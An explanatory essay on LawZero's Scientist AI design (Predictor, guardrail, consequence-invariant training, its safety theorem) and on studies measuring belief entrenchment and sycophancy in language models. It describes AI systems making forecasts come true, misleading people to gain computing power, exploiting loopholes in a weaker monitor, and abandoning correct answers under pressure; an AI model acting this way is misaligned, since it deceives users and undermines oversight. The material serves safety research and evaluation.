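The factual form can also express hypotheses. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" can be written in that form even if the data doesn't contain the answer. Whether the claim is true is then a latent variable, the statistical term for an unobserved quantity. A user who asks in the factual form should get the probability that the claim is true, whereas an ordinary language model gives the probability that a piece of text comes next. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the main purpose of the verified facts is to teach the model this form. Those facts could all be theorems, even if the user asks only about psychology.

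Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. Sorting verified facts from testimony is difficult because it takes judgment. Their examples of verified fact include "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* includes the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Neither is an instrument reading or a theorem, so someone had to judge the evidence strong enough. The rules of the sorting software therefore still depend on a choice about who decides what is true. That choice does less harm here than in a standard used to judge every statement, because most contested claims would enter as testimony for the system to weigh.

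An attacker could also try to pass off falsehoods as facts. A listener raised this after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), and Bengio replied that only data known to be true would get the factual form. The model would then treat a poisoned web page only as evidence that the page contained certain words. According to the 2026 paper, this does not rule out attacks on the sorting software itself.

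### Predicting the claim instead of the assertion

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes that number towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs (the prior) once all the evidence is in:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here Q is the Predictor's answer and D is the contextualized dataset. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for anything as large as human knowledge. Bengio and colleagues define the training objective by requiring that only the posterior score zero.

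A small example shows how far the posterior can be from imitation. Suppose the claim is that a certain supplement prevents colds, and its prior probability is 0.3. People who try the supplement say that it works with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't, since most people who take anything in winter will have some weeks without a cold. The probability that a given person says it works is

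0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69.

A model that imitates these people perfectly will therefore say that the supplement works 69% of the time. The probability that it does work, given that one person has said so, is the share of that 0.69 which comes from the case where the claim is true:

0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The testimony raises the probability only from 30% to 39%, because people say almost the same thing whether or not the supplement works. Further testimony counts only if it is independent:

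| Evidence | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| No testimony | 30% |
| One person says it works | 39% |
| Two people say so independently | 49% |
| Ten people say so independently | 96% |
| Ten people say so, but nine just repeat the first | 39% |

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people making the claims without having to believe the claims. As the last two rows of the table show, this depends on the system working out that the sources copied each other or share a mistake. Contextualization only supplies the names and dates that would help it do so.

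The system also has to learn the 0.9 and the 0.6, and it can't infer them from how often people make the claim. Suppose instead that the prior is 0.7 and that people praise the supplement with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. They will still praise it 69% of the time, but the posterior after one recommendation is now 91%. An imitator performs equally well in both cases without distinguishing them. A truth-predictor could learn something from how often independent sources agree across many similar claims, but it would still need some measurements or proofs to establish which pattern of agreement correlates with truth.

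### The Explainer and its trace

A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to a query, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted x, the Explainer must also propose "x is true". The Predictor must then assign x a probability even in subjects such as politics, where the data consist almost entirely of testimony.

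Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to do well in this process because they explain many observations at once. If a compound has some property, that fact accounts for laboratory readings, papers in several languages and the complaints of people who tried it. This expectation is reasonable when the evidence is varied, but when the evidence is thin, a coherent error that everyone repeats can be as short to describe as the truth and explain the records equally well. The paper treats the expectation as an assumption and calls for testing it in any working system.

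Suppose a user now asks whether a controlled trial next year will find fewer colds among people who take the supplement. The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can go through the Explainer, which might propose the statement "the supplement works". If the Predictor puts that at 0.39, and gives the trial a 0.8 chance of success if the supplement works and 0.05 if it doesn't, the answer is

0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.05 ≈ 0.34.

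In practice, the Explainer would sample several sets of statements and the system would average the results. The system can then return the statements as a trace alongside the final number. The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the generator, accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral Predictor scores them.

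### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harm H, which the designers have described in ordinary language, if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase in risk = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld).

The system returns "noprediction" if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and the system would presumably refuse.

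Designers choose both the harm and the threshold, and Bengio describes the threshold as a decision for society. A refusal based on the threshold doesn't show whether the withheld number was accurate, so an auditor would have to see the estimates behind the refusal to tell sensible caution from suppression.

### Training that ignores consequences

If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, it has an incentive to make those forecasts come true. Marchal and colleagues' agent did this when it traded on its own market prediction. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio adds that such a system might mislead people to get more computing power, or try to make the world simpler so that it is easier to predict.

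Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Nothing in the training objective, the updates to the network or the choice between saved versions may depend on what happens, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen, when people use the Predictor's answers. Developers may score the Predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but they may not release two versions and keep the one that forecasts better in the world. They may add what happened after a release to the data for a later training run if they treat it like any other evidence. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

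Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. If the prior treats two possible futures as exactly alike, their labels can be swapped everywhere. A consequence-invariant training process must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way, so it cannot favour the one that brings about a particular future. In their example, a point moves randomly left or right along a line, and the announced prediction affects the odds. The symmetry rules out a Predictor that drives the point towards a spot on the right from both sides, but permits one that drives it towards the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the practical rule. They also note that outsiders would find it hard to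 certify consequence invariance from a system's behaviour.

### What the main theorem bounds

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that using the Predictor behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, compared with a system that never answers, by more than a limit set in advance. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior. It then says that, at every step of training,

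P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of Predictors in any band that are dangerous before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. As an invented example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

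The proof assumes that a finite C exists and then takes a few lines of algebra. It gives no value for C or R, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The safety case rests on arguments that both are small. R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm results. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm.

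Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rely on independence, and that the chatbot figures are only illustrative. But the illustration makes the conclusion look safer than it is, since the errors of neural networks tend to occur together. A network that had learned to underrate the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 errors through that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right, and so would show up in the training objective. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the objective barely penalizes the harmful errors. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search would not confirm it.

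Two further assumptions concern the posterior. The first is that the prior and the data are not rigged to favour some outcome. The second is that a perfect Predictor, with its guardrail, is safe enough over the whole period of use. Checking answers one at a time does not establish the second assumption, because many harmless answers can add up to a harmful plan.

Even if all this holds, the result only covers safety according to the posterior, which may be wrong about the world. If a new chemical is toxic but the data contain no sign of it, the posterior will rate the chemical as harmless, the guardrail will let through advice to use it, and the Predictor will still count as safe under the theorem. The result also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

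### Eliciting latent knowledge

Getting a model to report what it has inferred is harder than making it accurate. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose developers train a network to answer questions about X-ray images, using radiologists' verdicts as the correct answers, and it becomes better than the radiologists at detecting a faint kind of fracture. It could answer "Is there a fracture?" by reporting what it has inferred from the image or by predicting what a radiologist would conclude. Both methods give the same answer when the radiologists are right. But when the radiologists missed a fracture, the recorded verdict is "no", and training rewards the network for saying "no" too. The network may therefore learn to report that there is no fracture even when it has detected one.

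Bengio's answer has two parts. First, the separate syntax lets users ask about the fracture itself. The original problem assumed unnamed latent variables hidden somewhere in the network, but Bengio's are sentences in ordinary language, so their meaning carries over from the many other sentences that use the same words. Second, he promises less than full disclosure. In his 2025 talk, he treats the Predictor as a classifier that outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". It may output "unknown" even when it has computed the answer, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be reliable. That would suffice for a guardrail, which can block any action whose safety is unknown. Future harms are rarely certain either way, so the guardrail would use statements about their probability. The Predictor can classify a statement such as "The posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90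 and 0.95" because it is itself either true or false.

The promise is about the long run, and the formal argument for it relies on a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask it. It follows directly that confident answers the posterior does not support become rare. Whether real training would bring the Predictor that close is an empirical question.

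Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, doubted that a distinction learned from mathematics and the hard sciences would carry over to psychology or geopolitics, and could imagine it "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the Predictor would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as an honest system should when it lacks evidence. This reply doesn't address the possibility that the factual form has acquired the wrong meaning. In mathematics, training can separate "x is true" from "well-informed people would conclude that x", because the data include proofs that overturned expert opinion. In a subject known only through testimony, the two statements explain the records about equally well, so a Predictor that had learned the second meaning could be highly confident and still be reporting human opinion.

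Bengio was asked after the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named this sort of drift in the meaning of the latent variables. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with that of a normal language model. Such tests would catch gross errors but are poorly suited to detecting this drift, because the normal model learned from human text and may make the same error. It would be more informative to test the Predictor on questions that experts got wrong and that were later settled by a measurement kept out of the training data.

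Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem. The network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as sentences, and the Explainer would not reveal them. Finding such beliefs would take other tools, such as probes that read a model's internal activity.

### Does the trace show why the Predictor gave its number?

When the system answers through the Explainer, the trace is part of the calculation, whereas an ordinary reasoning trace isn't guaranteed to be linked to the answer. An auditor who sees 0.39, 0.8 and 0.05 can recompute the 34% chance of a successful trial, dispute the 0.8, and see how much a different figure would change the answer. Training also penalizes sets of statements whose probabilities contradict each other, so it should penalize a rationale that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion.

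But the trace stops at the intermediate probabilities. The network produced the 0.39 in a single pass, and the trace doesn't show whether it came from weighing testimony, from a partly memorized trial or from a bias in the data. The auditor can ask for an explanation of the 0.39, but will get more statements with unexplained probabilities. The trace also includes only the statements that the Explainer proposes. If it never proposes "the manufacturer paid for the recommendations", the arithmetic can be correct while the most important consideration is missing. When the Predictor answers without the Explainer, there is no trace.

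The trace can show how a conclusion follows from certain intermediate beliefs, which is much of what an auditor wants, but it doesn't show where those beliefs came from. Although the records in the training data carry sources and dates, the paper doesn't describe a way to link a probability to the particular records that produced it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Accuracy can't determine which answer a model should give when the answer itself decides the outcome. Suppose voters trust a model so much that they tend to elect whichever candidate it favours. If it announces that candidate A has a 90% chance of winning, A's chance becomes 90%, and if it announces 10%, A's chance becomes 10%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so choosing between them means choosing the likely winner.

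Scientist AI handles this by treating the release of an answer as an event in the world. The Predictor estimates A's chance on the supposition that the system announces q, for various values of q, and a consistent forecast is one that matches its own effect:

q = Q(A wins | the system announces q).

In the election there are two such values. There may also be none, as when a bank would be rescued if it were forecast to fail, but would fail if it were forecast to survive. When there are several, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower predicted risk of harm. This is better than leaving the choice to the network, but it is still a political decision, even if the Predictor is called neutral. The method also needs accurate answers about announcements the system never made, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as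 an open problem.

### Would anyone build it?

The formal argument applies only to a Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has. He expects ongoing development costs to be similar to those of current models, since the Predictor can use their architectures and methods. Using a full-scale Predictor to monitor an existing agent would roughly double computing costs. He suggested that a guardrail could be smaller because it specializes in predicting harm, but warned that a capable agent can find loopholes in a less capable monitor. It isn't clear how small a guardrail could be before that became a problem.

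Companies mostly want agents, and a Predictor that only answers questions might not be able to compete with systems that act and run experiments. Developers could turn it into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal, then taking that action if the guardrail allows it. Bengio thinks a similar safety argument will extend to such agents, but the 2026 paper leaves them for later work, so customers might buy the part of the system that the theorem doesn't cover.

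Bengio also predicts that Scientist AI will reason better than current models, because it has to build arguments out of statements that it can check one by one. Wiblin was sceptical because he thought companies would already be investing in the approach if it promised more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies mostly focused on small improvements to what they already do. The paper argues that the Predictor could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model can predict, but it does not test this in practice.

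LawZero has not yet reported a trained Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, still presents the experiments as proposals, and in November 2026 Be Giant described the system as under construction. The one experimental paper listed on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models notice when someone disturbs their internal activity, so it provides no direct evidence about whether the Predictor would work.

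Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train small models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would take a larger existing model and continue its training with the new objective and contextualized data. This second approach would lose the mathematical guarantee, but it would show whether deception falls during training and whether ability suffers. Changes in ability would be hard to measure. LawZero has found that most open models score lower on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

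Lower scores on a deception test would be encouraging, but they would not show whether the model predicts what is true, because a model can stop deceiving people and still predict what they would conclude. To find out, the researchers would need to give the Predictor evidence that contradicts a popular belief and see whether the probability it assigns to that belief follows the evidence.

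## How can we test whether a model changes its mind for good reasons?

We can rarely tell from a single change of mind whether a model had a good reason for it. If a model's credence in a claim rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after it reads a report, the report may contain a strong argument, or the model may have already favored the claim and treated whatever it read as support. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many changes. Some test whether a model's updates can be predicted in advance, since a rational reasoner's cannot. Others compare how a model responds to evidence with how it responds to pressure alone.

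### Why a rational reasoner cannot predict its own updates

Take again the supplement that may prevent colds. A reasoner with a prior of 0.3 is about to hear from one person who has tried it. With probability 0.69 the person will say that it works, and the credence will rise to 0.39. With probability 0.31 the person will say that it doesn't, and the credence will fall to 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.31 ≈ 0.10. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average

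0.69 × 0.39 + 0.31 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30,

which is the prior. The credence is certain to move, but the expected movement is zero. A reasoner who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have grounds for being more confident today.

Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. If Δb is the credence after reasoning minus the credence before, a rational reasoner satisfies

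E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0 for every p from 0 to 1.

They call one kind of violation belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believes, whatever the evidence. To measure it, they collect a model's credences before and after reasoning on many questions and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + error.

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. It is positive when high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

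Suppose a model starts three questions at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and its updates are −0.05, 0 and +0.05. The priors differ from their mean by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and the updates average zero. The slope is

[(−0.3)(−0.05) + (0)(0) + (0.3)(0.05)] / [0.09 + 0 + 0.09] = 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17.

Each update looks small and might be justified, but a slope of 0.17 over hundreds of questions would mean that the model's starting opinion helps predict which way reasoning will shift it.

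### What the Martingale Score found

The study covered six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, assessed contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the text as a judge and assigned a probability after each step.

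With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper review and 0.103 on contested opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the bias can build up over a long argument. Telling a model to think critically made almost no difference. The overall average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate did better on forecasting, where none of its scores was significantly different from zero. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was the least entrenched.

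All three negative scores came from paper review, in runs where the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, even though that instruction should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

In forecasting, set-ups with more entrenchment tended to produce worse predictions. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly above. This is a correlation across experimental set-ups, so some other weakness could cause both the entrenchment and the errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the same link for paper review.

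### What the score cannot detect

A model that ignores all evidence gets the same Martingale Score as a perfect reasoner, because its updates are all zero and so its slope is zero. A model that raises every credence by 0.1 also scores zero, because the shift changes only the constant β₀ and leaves the slope at zero. Evaluators who use the score should therefore also test whether the model updates its credences at all when it should.

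A model that updates reasonably can also get a positive score if its starting credences are poorly calibrated. The martingale property concerns what the reasoner itself expects, and it carries over to a set of real questions only if the starting credences are calibrated. For example, an underconfident forecaster might say 60% about events that happen 90% of the time, and 40% about events that happen 10% of the time. Good evidence will usually push the high credences up and the low ones down, which gives a positive slope even though every update is reasonable. For the forecasting results, the link between the score and worse forecasts counts against this explanation. It is harder to rule out for the contested opinions, because they have no recorded outcomes.

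The most serious problem is that the estimates may not reflect the beliefs of the model being tested. The instructions asked GPT-4o for its own assessment of the question, as an "independent third-party observer", after reading each step. If a model writes a one-sided argument, GPT-4o's estimate may rise even though the model's own confidence hasn't changed. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72, but the humans were doing the same task, so the agreement indicates only that readers respond to the text in similar ways. It doesn't show how sure the model was.

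*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by applying the martingale property to a model's own sequence of answers. The test conditions only on the question and the model's previous answers, and checks whether the model's belief then drifts systematically. Because no new evidence arrives during the sequence, any systematic drift comes from the model itself.

### Seven ways of failing to seek the truth

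Entrenchment is only one way in which reasoning can go wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the post with the Latin-speaking model, lists seven, because its positive definition of truth-seeking was too hard to turn into a test. The study behind it found a promising measure for six of them:

| Failure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | A language model acting as judge, using debate | Promising |
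| Avoiding offence at the expense of substance | The same judge | Promising |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge | Promising |
| Confirmation bias | The Martingale Score | Promising |
| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether the model still raises opposing considerations after a user backs a false answer | Promising |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability | Promising |
| Vague claims that nobody could disprove | Whether the answer helps another model predict related facts found elsewhere | Failed |

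After calibration on three human-labelled examples, the debate-based judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.595. This is about the same as the 0.58 correlation between two committees that independently reviewed the same papers for a 2021 machine-learning conference. According to the post, the judge's correlation with human ratings might not hold if developers trained models to get high ratings from the judge.

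Mutual predictability measures how easily a separate, fixed model can predict a model's answer to one question from its answers to others. The idea is that true beliefs fit together, so a consistent set is more likely to be correct. But a consistent set can still be wrong. A model that had learned all of the Church's astronomy, for example, would have been quite predictable. Mutual predictability correlated strongly with ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), even after controlling for answer length and style. However, those ratings come from users voting for the answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreeable responses to invalid moral claims, so the correlation is weak evidence that mutual predictability tracks truth.

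The failed measure was meant to catch evasive writing, on the idea that a specific, testable answer should help another model predict relevant facts, such as web search results. But different predictor models disagreed about which answers helped, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings. The post suggests that chance associations between words may have outweighed the useful information.

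The study used its judge to compare models from before mid-2024, which are now several generations old. On forecasting, eight models spanning roughly a hundredfold range in size had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, where lower is better. The human crowd scored 0.15, well ahead of the best model, and the worst model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. These scores are weak evidence of how well today's models forecast. The relationships between the measures are more likely to hold for newer models, but that can't be assumed.

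### Training on the Brier score

For questions with known outcomes, developers can use the Brier score as a training reward. If an event has a true chance q and the model says p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the model's answer, and it is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 0.7, an answer of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both receive 0.25. A model therefore can't increase its reward on average by exaggerating or hedging.

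In the study, this training improved forecasts more than imitating good examples did. The model became better calibrated and better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, whereas imitation made calibration worse. Training on the Brier score also reduced the model's tendency to sacrifice substance to avoid offence.

For questions without known outcomes, the researchers rewarded a model for the share of considerations in a human answer that it also mentioned. They did not penalize it for raising points the human had missed or for reaching a different conclusion. The trained model produced many more relevant considerations, but its judgment did not obviously improve. Brier training should have improved its judgment, but applying the two training methods one after the other worked poorly.

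Improvement on one measure seldom carried over to another. Training on one measure had no benefit or did harm on a different one about half the time, and training on other measures never improved forecasting accuracy. Only two combinations transferred clearly. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models less confused about concepts, and training for accurate forecasts made their forecasts more consistent. Across system prompts, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at predicting paper acceptance. Truth-seeking, at least as these measures capture it, looks more like a loose group of skills than a single trait, so an auditor can't assume that a model that scores well on one measure will score well on the others.

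### Beliefs that shift as a conversation grows

The Martingale Score covers a single stretch of reasoning, but assistants now work for hours with a growing record of what they have read and said. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this record affects their opinions. The researchers questioned a model, gave it a task, and then asked the same questions again. They also recorded what the model did, for example whether a model that spoke in favour of veganism would choose a vegan restaurant when it had to book one.

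Some of the tasks involved deliberate persuasion. Two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In other tasks, nobody was trying to change the model's mind: it read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the share of answers and actions that changed, with persuasion based on relevant facts:

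| Task | GPT-5: stated belief | GPT-5: action | Claude 4 Sonnet: stated belief | Claude 4 Sonnet: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Models' stated beliefs and actions often changed by different amounts. After web research, GPT-5 changed hardly any of its stated political views but about a tenth of its actions, so an auditor who only asked for its opinions would have found almost no change. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

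A model should sometimes change its answer when given a good argument. Geng and colleagues tested whether the facts in the texts caused the shifts by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question. This did not consistently reduce the shifts, and Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83 to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. The texts' general slant apparently affected the answers more than their content about the question did. However, the researchers chose the sentences with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so they could have missed passages that were only indirectly relevant.

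*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) extended the time scale to simulated relationships of 10 to 50 sessions. The benchmark contains 2,400 of these, covering health, politics, personal values and products. People wrote 40% of them and a language model generated the rest. In some sessions the user sees new evidence and changes position, and in others the conversation offers no new evidence. Human annotators scored the user's views after every session on scales from −1 to +1, and the tested model had to estimate the same scores.

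Belief Revision Accuracy compares the model's error in estimating a user's belief with how much that belief actually changed. If a user moves from −0.4 to +0.4 after reading about a clinical trial and the model estimates +0.2, its accuracy is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with evidence in which the model noticeably changed its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o had the highest revision accuracy of the seven models tested, all from around 2024. It scored 0.83 on accuracy and 0.42 on sensitivity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.63.

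These scores concern the user's beliefs, not the model's. If a user becomes convinced that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model that records the change exactly gets full marks, regardless of its own beliefs about vaccines. Myakala and colleagues also interpret low scores on another metric, the Drift Coherence Score, as a sign that models nudge users towards new opinions. The experiment can't support this interpretation, because the conversations were written in advance and the model only estimated what the user believed. The metric's formula is also flawed, because it gives a perfect score whenever the user's views stay the same, regardless of what the model does. BeliefShift is useful for testing how well an assistant tracks its user's beliefs, but it provides little evidence about whether the assistant changes its own mind for good reasons.

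### Separating evidence from pressure

A more direct approach is to apply evidence and pressure separately. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this in two-turn conversations. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A good reasoner would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Four small open models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, on average across four sets of questions, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones when they saw the note. All four made fewer corrections when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

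Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, and found that this often made them worse at learning from evidence. In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often but also corrected its errors about 54 points less often when shown the evidence. Someone testing only for sycophancy would have counted this model as a success. Training the models to both resist pressure and learn from evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

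In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They added a claim in favour of one option and varied its source. All four models followed credible sources, such as a textbook or a lookup tool, more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt included a better accuracy record for it. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that they weren't simply seeking the user's approval. On this account, much factual sycophancy is giving an unsupported remark too much weight as evidence.

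In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers suggested by the user and 27% of those suggested by reliable sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Sonnet 5 accepted suggestions too readily, but Opus 5 hardly distinguished a reliable source, such as a textbook, from a user's guess, a weakness that the rate for user suggestions alone would not show. In the models tested, system prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered the adoption rates for both users and reliable sources.

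Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a model should change its confidence in an answer if its starting confidence and the reliability of the source are known. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the others. A source then says the answer is B. If the source is right 80% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the model should lower A to about 0.65, raise B to about 0.29, and keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, the model should raise B to about 0.66 and switch. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use this kind of calculation as a standard for judging updates, but they do not think models reason this way. In ordinary conversation, the reliability of a source is seldom known.

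The designs so far compare evidence and pressure on different questions or in different prompts. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, cross the two around a single proposition, such as "The patient should receive antibiotics." The model sees four versions of the case: with new medical evidence, with a request from someone who wants a particular answer, with both, and with neither. Neutral text replaces whatever is missing. Suppose the model's probability is 40% with neither, 65% with evidence alone, 50% with pressure alone and 70% with both. Then

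effect of evidence = ½[(65 − 40) + (70 − 50)] = 22.5 points,

effect of pressure = ½[(50 − 40) + (70 − 65)] = 7.5 points.

Across 36 such cases, the results depended on how the question was asked. Effects on judgments and recommended actions can range from −1 to +1. When asked whether it supported the proposition, the small model Qwen3-8B appeared to respond more to evidence (an effect of 0.35) than to pressure (0.12). When asked to recommend an action, it appeared to respond more to pressure (0.18) than to evidence (−0.04, close to zero). Changing the neutral text or the sampling settings also altered some estimates.

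An instruction to resist pressure can backfire by making a model move away from whatever answer the person wants. Such an instruction reduced Gemma 3 12B's net movement towards the requested answer by about 9 points, but increased its total movement under pressure, counted in either direction, by about 7 points. The net score alone would suggest an improvement, even though pressure still determines the answers of a model that automatically disagrees.

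### What a dated history of credences would add

All of these tests need an experimenter who can rerun the model under controlled conditions. An auditor investigating a real decision needs to know what the model believed before the decisive message arrived, and the model's later explanation may misstate this. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a remedy on five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. Before reading a user's feedback, the model privately writes down its main claims, its confidence in each and the checks supporting them. Under the method's rule for using this record, if the model was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps its work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, it investigates.

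Without a record, a complaint that named no fault lowered the models' confidence by about as much in correct work as in incorrect work. When they reviewed changes to software, such complaints made them reverse 12.2% of their correct judgments. With the record and the rule, the figure fell to 0.02%. Part of that improvement is built in, since the rule says to hold firm against vague complaints. A review of 20 reports and calculations is more informative because it included real errors and varied the time of writing:

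| | Correct work spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Real errors fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The same record helped far less when the model wrote it after reading the complaint. An explanation a model writes after an objection is a poor guide to what it believed before, which is the study's most useful finding for an auditor. The record's benefit varied between models. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, spoiled none of its 15 correct pieces of work when it had no record and one when it had a record. On a set of open-ended questions, though, the record cut its mistaken reversals from 8.5% to 3.6%.

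Bui designed the record to help the model. A system that stores explicit beliefs could keep a similar record for outsiders, with an entry for every change. For the supplement, it might look like this:

| Time | Credence that it works | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 0.30 | Nothing yet |
| 09:10 | 0.39 | One person said that it worked |
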